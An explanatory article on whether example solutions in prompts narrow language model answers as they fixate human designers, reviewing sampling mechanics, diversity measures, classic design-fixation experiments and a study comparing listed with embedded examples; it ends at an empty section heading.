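# Example solutions in prompts: whether they narrow a language model's answers as they fixate human designers, and what that does to capability evaluations

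## What example solutions do in a prompt, and what it means for answers to narrow

An example solution, or exemplar, is a solution to the same problem or a similar one that a solver sees before or during an attempt. Designers use mood boards, engineers look up old patents, and teachers work through one problem before assigning the rest. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Formulating or Fixating*, a study of how people use examples, note that exemplars sometimes inspire better ideas and sometimes keep people too close to what they have just seen. Psychologists call the second effect fixation. People reproduce features of the exemplar more often than they would have without it, and they miss other solutions. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that telling people not to copy does not reliably help.

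Users routinely include example solutions in their requests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers include them in tests of what a model can do. Design researchers have long studied whether examples narrow people's answers and whether it matters how the examples are presented. Both questions now apply to models as well. Experiments on people have compared presentations directly. For language models, no published experiment appears to have compared the variety of solutions when examples are given as a list with the variety when they are placed inside the problem, so part of the case has to rest on related evidence.

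Suppose a town's water office asks a model for ten ways households could use less water. Without examples, the model might suggest low-flow shower heads, shorter showers, fixing leaks, rain barrels and a tariff that rises with use. The office then sends the same request with two example solutions, a low-flow shower head and a tap that shuts itself off, both of which are gadgets. If the model now suggests ten gadgets, someone who reads only that reply cannot tell whether it could have suggested anything else.

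### How a model gets from prompt to answer

Language models of the usual kind write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate these probabilities in *The Token Not Taken* for a customer-support program with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

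| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the candidate tokens. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and a temperature near zero makes the model almost always choose the top token.

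An exemplar acts on the scores themselves, because the model computes them from the whole text so far, exemplars included. For a complete answer y to a prompt x, the probabilities of the single steps multiply:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability of each token in the reply depends on the prompt x and on the tokens before it. If x gives two gadgets as example solutions, they can make the reply more likely to start describing a gadget, and that opening makes the rest more likely to describe one too.

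A model's answers are somewhat narrow even without an exemplar. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes how repeated answers to one prompt tend to express a single idea in slightly different phrasings. The program draws each answer independently, and nothing in the procedure discourages it from producing similar likely answers again. Raising the temperature makes the answers more spread out, but the program still draws each one without regard to the others. An exemplar's effect is how much it increases or reduces this baseline narrowness.

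### Zero-shot and few-shot prompting

An exemplar, or demonstration, is an example solution in a language model's prompt, usually a question paired with its answer. Zero-shot prompting uses no exemplars, one-shot prompting uses one, and few-shot prompting uses a small number. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives a prompt whose first line is "Night: Noche" and whose second line is "Morning:". The prompt contains no instruction, but the one demonstration is enough to specify translation from English to Spanish.

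In in-context learning, a model uses material in its prompt to do a task, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Schulhoff and colleagues warn that the word "learn" is misleading here, since a demonstration may only point to a skill the model already had.

Examples are therefore meant to be copied to some extent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises people who write few-shot prompts to give every example exactly the same structure, because the model mimics the pattern, and to vary the inputs so that they cover the range users will send. Copying becomes a problem when the model carries over something the prompt's author thought incidental, such as the fact that both water-saving ideas were gadgets.

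### The same two exemplars, presented differently

Suppose that the water office also has a breakdown of one household's daily use. In list presentation the exemplars follow one another, apart from the problem they bear on:

> Daily use: toilet 90 litres, shower 80, taps 50, laundry 40, garden 40.
> Example solutions: (1) a shower head that limits the flow; (2) a tap that shuts itself off.
> Suggest ten ways to use less water.

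In embedded presentation they sit inside the problem's own materials:

> Daily use: toilet 90 litres; shower 80 (example: a shower head that limits the flow); taps 50 (example: a tap that shuts itself off); laundry 40; garden 40.
> Suggest ten ways to use less water.

Both prompts contain the same facts, but the embedded one makes clear that the examples address two of the five entries and leave out the toilet, the laundry and the garden. The reader has to infer this from the list.

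In chat-turn presentation, the exemplars appear as earlier turns in the conversation. The prompt contains a user message requesting a way to save water, followed by an assistant message with the shower head as the answer. A similar pair of messages covers the tap, and the real request comes last, with its breakdown. Special markers separate the messages. The exemplars are where the model's own earlier answers would be, though the model never wrote them.

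Software defaults often determine whether examples appear as inline text or as chat turns. The model-testing program lm-evaluation-harness turns few-shot examples into alternating user and assistant messages when the chat template is on, unless the tester disables this, according to its *chat templates* documentation. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark in which models locate objects in images, supplies five demonstrations as chat turns, except to Gemini Robotics ER 2, which gets them as text in a single turn. Format alone can change a score greatly. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, two solved examples before each question of a multiple-choice test. Under one wording of the instruction, accuracy was 0.882 without examples, 0.366 with the examples written inline and 0.895 with the same examples as chat turns. This is an extreme case, and the accuracy of Falcon3-3B,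 another small model, barely changed.

Chan and colleagues use "In-Context" for embedded presentation, but in research on language models, "in-context examples" are any demonstrations in a prompt. People in Chan and colleagues' experiment searched a grid for the square with the highest score. The In-Context group had ten already scored squares marked on the grid itself, while the List group had them in a list at the side. Demonstrations in a prompt mostly come one after another, which Chan and colleagues would call a list, so anyone who assumes the phrase means the same thing in both literatures gets the comparison backwards. The term's meaning also varies within AI research. Schulhoff and colleagues show that the 2020 paper on GPT-3 seems to count an instruction alone as in-context learning in one place and to reserve the term for few-shot prompts in another.

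### Copying, covering less and solving less

When people say that examples "narrow" a model's answers, they may mean that the answers repeat features of the examples, that they cover fewer kinds of solution, or that the model solves fewer problems. These effects often occur together, but they don't have to.

A model that copies from its examples can also solve more problems. The five demonstrations in *BOP-Refer* contain no images and show only the form of the expected output, the units, and the camera-based coordinate frame for positions. Copying these details helps a model, and the scores of Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fall by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points without the demonstrations. In programming tasks, *Show and Tell* (2025) found that examples raised the number of functions per file, which fits with models imitating how the examples divide up their code, though a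 program split into more functions may run just as well.

Answers can also become more alike without copying the examples. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) asked for metaphors for time after showing a few example metaphors. When the examples were well-known ones built on a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm, 82% of the answers made time a river and 17% made it a thief. With less familiar examples, built on a library, a garden and a kettle, rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the other 71% used something else. The examples' own images did not take over in either condition, so a check for copied features would have found little wrong with the first set of answers, although nearly all of them used one of two ideas. Because this comparison is between two sets of examples, it shows more about which examples narrow the answers than about whether giving examples narrows them at all.

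Answers can also become more varied without being right more often. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* introduces a method that draws a pool of answers and picks a subset whose members are both likely and unlike one another. On school mathematics problems, the method made the chosen solutions more varied, but the chance that at least one was right changed by no more than 0.01. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) used prompts with eight demonstrations of a classification task, each with a nonsense word in place of the proper label. When all eight used the same word, four models put over 92% of their probability on it. When the demonstrations used five different nonsense words, the probability spread among those five, and the correct answer still received less than 0.2%.

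Here, fixation in a model means only copying that crowds out other solutions, and it implies nothing about a mind. Many writers use the word more loosely. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that keep returning to familiar ideas, although its prompts contain no example solutions. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, given a list of the machines available in a workshop, often fixated on the last one listed. That observation came from a design project, with no comparison prompt to test it against.

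### Measuring each effect

The natural measure of copying is the share of exemplar features that the answers reproduce. The two water-saving exemplars share four features: each is a device, fits onto the plumbing, works without attention and has to be bought. If a reply proposes a tap aerator (four features), a rain barrel (two, because it is a device and has to be bought) and shorter showers (none), the share is 6 out of 12, or 0.5. This has to be compared with the score for answers to the bare request, because gadgets are common answers even without exemplars. If those answers score 0.3, the exemplars account for the other 0.2. Researchers sometimes judge overall resemblance as well. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people wrote prompts for an image generator after seeing an example design, and the images resembled the example in concept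 in 44% of cases.

Measuring coverage requires counting distinct solution types. Say that ten answers to the bare request include three devices, two habits, two repairs, two ways to reuse water and one tariff, for a total of five types. With the gadgets in the prompt, the ten answers are eight devices and two repairs, for a total of two types. A plain count gives one stray answer as much weight as a large group. An effective number corrects for this, and *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses one called the Vendi score. If answers of the same type are treated as identical and answers of different types as completely dissimilar, the score equals exp(−Σ s ln s), where s is each type's share of the answers. The first set scores about 4.7 and the second about 1.6, while an even split between two types would score exactly 2.

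Sorting answers into types takes judgement, and many studies instead measure distances between text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. As an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, suppose the shower head is (1, 0), the self-closing tap is (0.8, 0.6) and the rain barrel is (0, 1). The distance is 0.2 between shower head and tap, 1.0 between shower head and barrel, and 0.4 between tap and barrel, so the mean pairwise distance is about 0.53.

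Small differences in how diversity is defined can change the score. Carichon and colleagues describe their measure as the average pairwise distance, but the formula in their appendix averages each idea's distance to its nearest neighbour. For the three water ideas, that gives about 0.27, half the average pairwise distance. Embedding distance can also increase when only the wording of an idea changes.

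### One response or many

Each diversity measure should be applied to many responses to a single question. If a model lists the same five types of water saving in every reply, any one response looks varied, but a hundred responses still contain only five types. Someone has to run the prompt many times to see this. One practitioner interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had enlisted her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times, looking for rare outputs. *Know Thy Reasoner* draws up to 32 responses to each question. If the responses came from different questions, differences between the questions would be counted as diversity in the answers.

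Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared ways of collecting several solutions to the same school mathematics problem. They measured variety as the percentage of arithmetic steps in the set that were distinct. With Qwen3-8B, this was 34.7% for independent samples, 64.1% for a single response listing several solutions, and 79.8% for successive requests that each included the earlier solutions in the prompt and asked for a new one. Mean accuracy was about 0.9 for all three methods. The single response's advantage over independent samples may be partly an artefact, since it held fewer solutions on average (2.8 against 4.2) and a smaller set has less room for repeats. Smaller sets can't explain the higher score for successive requests, which yielded 4.9 solutions on average.

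This result complicates any simple claim that solutions in a prompt narrow the answers that follow. The model could see the earlier solutions, and the request for a new one seems to have led it to avoid them. Successive requests sometimes lowered accuracy. With the larger Qwen3-14B, mean accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.73, though Troshin and colleagues attribute part of such losses to answers that their software failed to read.

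People who evaluate capabilities want to know the most that a model can do, and an example in the prompt can change the result. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that, on questions in Arabic, adding one example reduced the measured gap between a model and a copy with half its weights removed, from 12.5 points to 1.0. If examples also limit repeated attempts to one kind of solution, then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, may understate what the model could have done with a different prompt.

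## How examples fixate human designers: the classic experiments

Research on fixation in designers began with *Design Fixation* (1991), in which David Jansson and Steven Smith set mechanical engineering students problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Some of the students also received a drawing of a possible solution, while the others worked from the problem alone. According to *Design Fixation: A Cognitive Model*, the drawing served as a sample of the format for answers.

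Jansson and Smith counted each person's designs and checked them for features of the drawing. According to 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an online outline of the paper, these features included top mounting, suction cups and railings for the tyres in the bicycle rack problem, and leaking, straws and mouthpieces in the coffee cup problem. In one experiment, 15 students worked without a drawing and 16 with one. On every problem, features of the drawing were more common in the designs of people who had seen it. This also held for 13 professional engineers at a company in Fort Worth, Texas.

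Copying a good feature may be sensible reuse, so copying a flawed one is better evidence of fixation. In a paper two years later, Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher noted that people in the 1991 experiments also copied unsuitable features, even ones the instructions ruled out. The example measuring cup had no overflow device, and people who had seen it tended to leave one out too.

### Creatures and toys

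In a design problem, people may stay close to an example because other workable solutions are hard to find. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) therefore chose tasks with no right answer. They gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to draw new creatures for an uninhabited planet like Earth and 20 minutes to draw new toys. Before each task, about half the students looked at three example drawings for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail, and the example toys all had a ball, used electronics and involved a lot of physical activity.

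Seeing the examples raised the average rate of the three features from 11% to 24% for creatures and from 22% to 35% for toys. The share of creatures with tails rose from 15% to 37%, and the share with antennae from 5% to 17%. The share of toys with balls rose from 11% to 31%. Four legs and electronics became only slightly more common, and those differences could be due to chance. Both groups of students drew about three creatures and three toys each.

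The students might have assumed that the experimenters wanted something like the examples. To check, Smith and colleagues had another 80 students draw creatures, divided into four groups. The average rate of the three features was 16% without examples and 25% with them. It was 33% among students told that such examples restrict creativity and that their ideas should be as different as possible, and 44% among students told that the examples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable. The increase from 16% to 25% was only borderline significant, and the difference between 25% and 33% could be chance. But the students who were trying to be different still used the features clearly more often than those who had seen no examples, and Smith and colleagues concluded that the copying was unintentional.

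These experiments show copying but not necessarily fixation, because nobody counted how many kinds of creature each student drew. A student may have added a copied tail to an otherwise original animal.

### Which designers, and which examples

Purcell, Williams and Gero soon repeated the original experiment with people from several design disciplines and added another example drawing (*Fixation Effects*, 1993). They found clear fixation only when both the discipline and the drawing matched the original. The new drawing had no effect on anyone, including the engineers.

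Terry Purcell and John Gero reviewed these experiments in 1996, in *Design and other types of fixation*. Mechanical engineering students showed fixation, but industrial design students did not. One explanation is that industrial designers are trained to produce many novel ideas. Another is that the example drawing used principles engineers already know. If the second is right, an example fixates people by directing them to something they already know, and industrial designers might fixate on a different drawing.

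Cardoso and Badke-Schaub (2009), in *Idea Fixation in Design*, found fixation in industrial design students. They asked the students to design devices for fetching a book from a high shelf. Eight students saw a picture of a hand-held grabber, eight read a description of it, and eight had neither. The researchers checked the ideas for four features of the grabber, such as a pole and mechanical fingers. Students who saw the picture used these features about 16 times each, against about 7 times in both other groups. But they also had more ideas (11.4 each, against 7.0 without an example), so some of the difference in totals came from having more ideas. Per idea, they used about 1.4 features against 0.9. The grabber's fingers were too thick to fit between tightly packed books, yet the picture group proposed 15 devices that clamp books from the sides, against 5 in each of the other groups.

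The written description may have had little effect because students could ignore it. One said in a questionnaire that they hadn't read it because it "limits your ideas". Each group had only eight people, so the experiment needs to be repeated with more people before anyone concludes that written descriptions don't fixate designers.

An example's effect also depends on its content. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, distinguish restrictive examples, which keep to the usual idea of the object, from expansive ones, which give it an unexpected property. In 2014, Agogué and colleagues tested the distinction by asking people for ways to drop a hen's egg from ten metres without breaking it. A parachute is restrictive, because most people think of slowing the fall anyway. Training a bird to catch the egg would be expansive. Compared with no example,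 a restrictive example made people's answers less original and an expansive one made them more original.

### Telling people to copy or not to copy

Smith and colleagues asked people for ideas that differed from the examples, without specifying what counted as different. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly used more precise instructions in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, which tested 303 first-year engineering students at Cambridge. The students had ten minutes to think of ways people could avoid buying bigger and bigger bicycles as they grow up. Most saw a sketch of an adjustable bicycle, which was either modular, with parts that swap, or telescopic, with parts that extend. The instructions under the sketch ranged from forbidding students to use its features to requiring them to. The table gives the average number of the sketch's features in each idea.

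| Instruction | Modular bicycle | Telescopic bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| No example shown | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| Make sure not to use its features | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| Avoid using its features | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| No instruction | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Consider using its features | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Make sure to use its features | 1.43 | 2.08 |

Encouragement clearly increased copying. Discouragement did not reduce it, but there was little to reduce, since students who saw the sketch without an instruction copied no more than students who had never seen it. This conflicts with the creature experiments, where people copied without encouragement and even against instructions.

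The kinds of idea did change. In the modular experiment, the 28 students without an example proposed 27 ideas that were not bicycles, nearly one each, while the 136 who saw the sketch proposed only 23, about one for every six students. Such ideas were rare among students who saw the sketch, whatever their instructions, but both groups produced between one and one and a half bicycle ideas per person.

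Students who followed the encouragement to copy the telescopic example produced fewer modular ideas than the group without an instruction, averaging 0.16 against 0.35. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this diversion. The result suggests that copying may crowd out a neighbouring solution, but the difference was borderline and they had not planned the comparison.

Other studies disagree on whether people can resist copying an example. Ward, Patterson and colleagues cite experiments on designing extraterrestrial animals, toys and carpets in which people copied examples even when told not to. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found in 2005 that warning people about an example's flaws wasn't enough, but that people copied less when told to avoid those flaws. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues found that teaching teams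 about fixation reduced the number of elements they copied, in a study of 12 teams of master's students working on three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Telling people exactly what to leave out seems to reduce copying more than a general request to be original.

### The results of 43 studies together

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and fewer categories of idea, but their ideas were more novel.

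A set of ideas can cover fewer categories and still be more novel, because researchers usually judge novelty by how rare an idea is among everyone's answers. Suppose the example for saving household water is a net that collects fog. Someone who sees it might propose ten kinds of fog net, all rare but in one category, while someone with no example might propose common ideas from five categories. The combined result supports the claim that examples reduce the number of categories people cover, but not the broader claim that they make people less creative.

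*Inspiration and fixation*, a review that concentrates on 25 similar experiments, found that researchers had varied 14 factors and that methods and results differed greatly. The effect on a particular group of designers could therefore be well above the average across such studies, or absent.

### How an example might have its effect

Smith and colleagues explain their results through memory. Something a person has just seen is easier to bring to mind, an effect called activation, so a student who starts a new creature soon thinks of a tail. The example can also come from the person's own memory. Ward found that people who said they had based their creatures on a particular Earth animal drew less innovative ones.

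Blocking is the stronger claim that what comes to mind first makes other things harder to retrieve. Smith and Steven Blankenship tested it with puzzles in which people look for a word that goes with three others. For "apple", "house" and "family", the answer is "tree". People who had earlier studied pairs such as "apple pie", "house warming" and "family secret" solved fewer of the puzzles. Similarly, people who are given some of the words from a list as a reminder recall fewer of the rest.

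Through activation alone, an example could add features to people's ideas without removing any. Blocking should make other solutions rarer, and the less accessible ones seem most likely to be affected. Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks examined this in 1996 with the creature task. People who saw examples drew more of the examples' features but no fewer novel or uncommon ones. The features that became rarer were common ones. This is evidence against the idea that examples block original ideas, at least in a task as open as inventing an animal.

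The example may also change how people understand the problem. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, doubt that a few arbitrary examples could be memorable enough to stop people from thinking of anything else. They argue that if fixation works as it does in classic puzzle experiments, the example must restrict the range of solutions a person considers. The missing non-bicycle ideas fit this explanation well, because students who saw a bicycle apparently took the task to be about bicycles. If so, two or more dissimilar examples should be enough to avoid the effect. It could also matter whether people see the examples in a list or inside the problem.

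### Would the ideas have come up anyway?

Perttula and Liikkanen also object to treating lower diversity as proof of fixation. Many people looking for ways to save water will think of a low-flow shower head. If the examples include one, and the researcher gives no credit for repeating an example, people who saw the examples lose an easy answer, and their score falls even if their thinking hasn't changed.

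To test this, Perttula and Liikkanen asked 16 mechanical engineering students to design a device that waters house-plants while the owner is away. Half saw four quite different examples, including hanging water bags, an ice cube in a thermostat bag and a pump with a timer. The researchers sorted the parts of every idea into categories by where the water came from, what regulated it, how it reached the plant and what powered the device. Students with examples covered 12.9 categories on average, and students without covered 13.0. Excluding categories already in the examples, the averages were 6.0 and 13.0. Categories from the examples were no more frequent among students who had seen them. The researchers concluded that the examples had used up likely solutions without making anyone conform.

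Most of the drop from 13 to 6 comes from the counting method. The control group's average is the same before and after the exclusion, so these students apparently kept their credit for the pumps and timers they proposed. Coverage was practically equal when both groups were counted the same way. The 6.0 matters to someone who already has the four examples and wants new solutions, but it doesn't show that the students searched less widely. With eight students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. It did show that examples can help, since 13 of the 47 new partial solutions in the example group came just after the student had referred to an example.

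The objection is weaker against the creature experiments, because tails appeared only 15% of the time among students who had seen no examples, well below the 37% among those who had. The bicycle experiments show how much such a baseline matters. A single group of students worked without an example, and the researchers scored the same 67 ideas against both sketches. The ideas averaged 0.36 features in common with the modular bicycle and 1.21 with the telescopic one, because extendable parts are a more obvious solution.

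### Fewer ideas, or more detailed ones?

An example may also change how much work people put into each answer. In the modular experiment, students without an example produced 2.4 ideas each, and students with one produced about 1.4. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* that students who saw an annotated sketch spent time drawing annotated sketches themselves, while the others often wrote just a few words.

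They reanalysed three earlier data sets, one of which has the same totals as the no-example and no-instruction groups of the modular experiment. In that data set, 34 of 67 ideas were text only in the group without an example, compared with 1 of 40 in the group with one. Average detail on a five-point scale was 2.7 without an example and 3.7 with one. The groups produced similar numbers of ideas that had both a drawing and text, 32 without an example and 39 with one.

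This weakens the finding about bicycles too. Of the 27 non-bicycle ideas in the group without an example, 20 were text only. Among ideas with both a drawing and text, 7 of 32 were not bicycles in the group without an example, against 4 of 39 in the group with one. The difference still suggests fixation, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive. The sketch may have both directed attention to bicycles and discouraged ideas that are hard to draw, such as a hire scheme. Its caption described it as a sample of how to present ideas, much like the drawing in the original 1991 experiments.

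The explanation works less well for the other two data sets, in which industrial design students had more time. Over 30 minutes, students without an example had 10.3 ideas each and students with one had 8.5, but the difference could be chance, and just 8% of the ideas in the group without an example were text only. In a 45-minute task on public transport in 2050, an example changed neither the number of ideas nor their detail. But Carlos Cardoso, Milene Gonçalves and Petra Badke-Schaub had found fixation in the transport data in 2012, both in the range of ideas and in the features people repeated, and extra time spent on drawing can't explain that result.

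## The experiment that compared a list of examples with examples placed in the problem

Chan and colleagues tested directly whether it matters where people see examples. They wanted a problem that required no expertise and had exact scores, so they used a treasure hunt. People saw a grid of 100 by 100 squares, each with a hidden score between 0 and 100. Clicking a square revealed its score as a colour, from dark blue for the lowest to dark red for the highest. Each person had 60 clicks to find the square with the highest score.

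An example in this task is a square whose score people can see before they start. Each scored round came with ten examples, none scoring above 80, so nobody could win by stopping at an example. The results cover 182 people hired through Amazon's crowd-work site, Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned to one of three layouts. In the embedded layout (65 people), the examples were coloured points on the grid. In the list layout (56 people), they appeared in a list beside the grid, with the same colours. In the dropdown layout (61 people), one example was visible beside the grid, and people had to open a menu to see the others.

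Everyone played a practice round without examples, then two scored rounds on different grids, one with diverse examples and one with similar examples. People who scored above 95 earned a 25-cent bonus, and people who found the 100 earned 50 cents.

### How the researchers built the grids and chose the examples

Each hidden landscape consisted of one broad hill with strong random bumps added. The bumps meant that neighbouring squares often had very different scores, and that some squares far from the hill scored well. Chan and colleagues chose these settings so that someone who kept moving to the best square nearby, a strategy known as hill-climbing, could easily get stuck on a bump. On a smooth landscape, climbing from the best example would work well, so the results apply to problems in which the best-looking example can mislead.

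The researchers measured the diversity of a set of examples with a determinant, a single number computed from a table of similarities. The details appear in a companion paper by the same team, *How Diverse Initial Samples Help and Hurt Bayesian Optimizers* (Kamrah, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2023). The similarity of two squares is

s = exp(−γd²)

where d is the distance between them and γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a set of two squares, the determinant is 1 − s². Two squares with a similarity of 0.9 therefore get a diversity of 0.19, and two squares with a similarity of 0.1 get 0.99.

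For each grid, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of ten squares. They took the diverse sets from the 1% with the highest determinants and the similar sets from the 1% with the lowest. Two almost identical squares bring the determinant close to zero wherever the other eight are, so the examples in a "similar" set were not necessarily all in one part of the grid.

### Starting from an example or building a picture of the problem

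Chan and colleagues distinguish between two ways of using examples. In the first, which they call stimulation, a person starts from a promising example and looks for something better nearby. This relies on the same kind of memory activation that may have led people to give the imaginary creatures tails. In the second, which they call model-based use, a person compares several examples to work out what the problem is like and then decides where to look. The model here is the person's own picture of the problem.

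A round might come with these ten examples, invented for illustration. Each has a column (counted from the left), a row (counted from the top) and a score.

> (25, 95): 18; (65, 25): 68; (15, 15): 25; (95, 85): 27; (15, 75): 74; (85, 35): 63; (35, 65): 31; (75, 5): 57; (5, 55): 22; (45, 15): 44

Here are the same examples on a coarse map, where each position stands for a block of ten by ten squares:

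```
 .  .  .  .  .  .  . 57  .  .
 . 25  .  . 44  .  .  .  .  .
 .  .  .  .  .  . 68  .  .  .
 .  .  .  .  .  .  .  . 63  .
 .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
22  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 .  .  . 31  .  .  .  .  .  .
 . 74  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  . 27
 .  . 18  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Anna starts at the highest score she finds, the 74. The squares around it score 58, 71, 40 and 77. She continues from the 77, reaches 82 after twenty clicks and spends most of her remaining clicks in the same area. The 74 is part of a small peak, and the higher one is on the other side of the grid.

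Ben notices that the 68, the 63 and the 57 are all in the upper right, while the three examples nearest to the 74 score only 22, 31 and 18. He decides the 74 is probably a lucky square and clicks in the gap between the 68, the 63 and the 57. He gets 79, 66 and 88, then searches more closely around the 88 and finds a 97.

Ben could have reached the same conclusion from the list, but he would have had to use ten pairs of numbers to work out which examples were close together. He can see that immediately on the map.

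### The scores

Chan and colleagues expected people to do better with the embedded layout and the list than with the dropdown, because the first two let people compare examples. But the list group did worst. The table shows the average of people's best scores.

| Layout | Practice round, without examples | Scored rounds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| List | 90.9 | 90.4 |
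| Dropdown | 91.2 | 93.4 |

The list group averaged significantly lower in the scored rounds than either of the other groups. People also did slightly better with diverse examples (92.7) than with similar ones (91.5).

These differences are small. Best scores in the practice round had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the 2.3-point difference between the embedded layout and the list is about a third of a standard deviation. The task may have been too easy to produce larger differences. People typically scored above 90 even without examples, although only 16% of participants ever reached 100.

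The list group scored about the same with examples as it had in the practice rounds without them, while the other two groups improved by about two points. If people normally improve with practice, the list may have cancelled that improvement. But no group played the later rounds without examples, so the size of the practice effect is unknown.

The embedded group's clearest advantage came at the start of the rounds with similar examples. Its first clicks averaged 60, compared with 52 for the list group and 51 for the dropdown group. After eight clicks, the groups' best scores so far averaged 81, 77 and 78, in the same order. The researchers tested each of the first 30 clicks separately and found significant differences between the groups only within the first eight. Over both scored rounds, the dropdown group still finished with a slightly higher average than the embedded group.

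### What people said and where they clicked

After the rounds, the researchers asked people how they had used the examples. Two researchers sorted the answers without knowing which layout each person had used. They classified the answer "Start at the reddest one and explore its surroundings" as using a starting point, and "To get an overview on which squares would be best" as building a picture.

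The researchers also plotted the distance between consecutive clicks for the first 30 clicks of every round. They classified a search as purely local if all the distances were short.

| | Embedded | List | Dropdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they used the examples to build a picture | 30.8% | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| Said they used the examples as starting points | 29.2% | 42.9% | 29.5% |
| Searched only locally, practice round | 5% | 7% | 15% |
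| Searched only locally, similar examples | 18% | 34% | 18% |
| Searched only locally, diverse examples | 18% | 25% | 23% |
| Searched only locally in both scored rounds | 4.6% | 16.1% | 8.2% |

People in the embedded group were significantly more likely to describe building a picture than people in either of the other groups. The differences in the use of starting points could be due to chance. The answers are therefore better evidence that the list discouraged people from building a picture than that it encouraged them to start from an example.

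Purely local search in both scored rounds was rare in every group, with nine people doing it in the list group and three in the embedded group. Good scores tend to keep people in the same area, so the researchers adjusted for the scores at the start of each block of ten clicks. After adjustment, the odds of purely local search were six times as high with the list as with the embedded layout, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 30. With similar examples alone, the odds were 2.6 times as high, and with diverse examples there was no significant difference.

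The practice round makes it less likely that the list group happened to include more people who prefer local search. In that round, purely local search was most common in the dropdown group, and the differences between the groups were not significant. People's tendency to search locally in the practice round also had almost no correlation with their tendency to do so later.

### Was it fixation?

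Chan and colleagues suggest that the list fixated people on the examples. This is plausible, but they had planned only to compare scores. They analysed the strategies afterwards to look for an explanation of a result that was the opposite of what they had predicted for the list. A new experiment would have to test that explanation.

The measure of local search also doesn't show that people copied anything. It records how far each click was from the previous one, not from the examples. Someone could ignore all ten examples, pick a random corner and search it thoroughly, and the researchers would classify this as hill-climbing. They might classify Ben's search the same way, since he went straight to a good area and stayed there. To demonstrate fixation, they would have to show that people clicked near the examples more often than they would have without them, and that they left more of the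 grid unexplored as a result. The click records contain the data for both comparisons, but the published analyses include neither.

With similar examples, the list group's first click scored about the same as the dropdown group's, even though the list group could see ten examples and most of the dropdown group had seen only one. The embedded group's higher scores show that the examples contained useful information for that choice, but the list group apparently made little use of it. This is a further reason to doubt that the list group was too attached to the examples. It seems more likely that the group had difficulty using them.

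The answers about strategy have another weakness. The researchers excluded 42 people who gave irrelevant answers, such as "nice", when asked how they had used the examples, then compared strategies using the remaining answers to that question. People who ignored the examples may have been more likely to give an irrelevant answer, and if the layout affected how many people gave one, the exclusions could have changed the comparison. The uneven sizes of the final groups (65, 56 and 61) are compatible with this but could also be due to chance.

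### What the dropdown group adds

The dropdown group had the highest scores but used the examples least. Of its 61 members, 37 didn't open the menu in either scored round, and 17 said they hadn't used the examples. Chan and colleagues therefore think the group behaved much like a control group without examples.

If so, the experiment is stronger evidence against the list than for the embedded layout. People given ten examples on the grid started faster than people given almost none but had no better final score, while people given ten examples in a list finished three points lower. Chan and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to harm creative work by intervening than to help it.

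The dropdown group is an imperfect control because everyone in it saw at least one example, and those who opened the menu looked at about seven on average. A group with no examples in the scored rounds would have shown whether the list made people do worse or only failed to help them.

Unlike most design problems, the task also fixes the range of possible solutions. Participants can only click within the grid, whereas students in the bicycle experiments could propose something other than a bicycle. Chan and colleagues accept that their results therefore apply only to searching a given set of possibilities, not to changing the problem itself.

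### The effort of turning a list into a map

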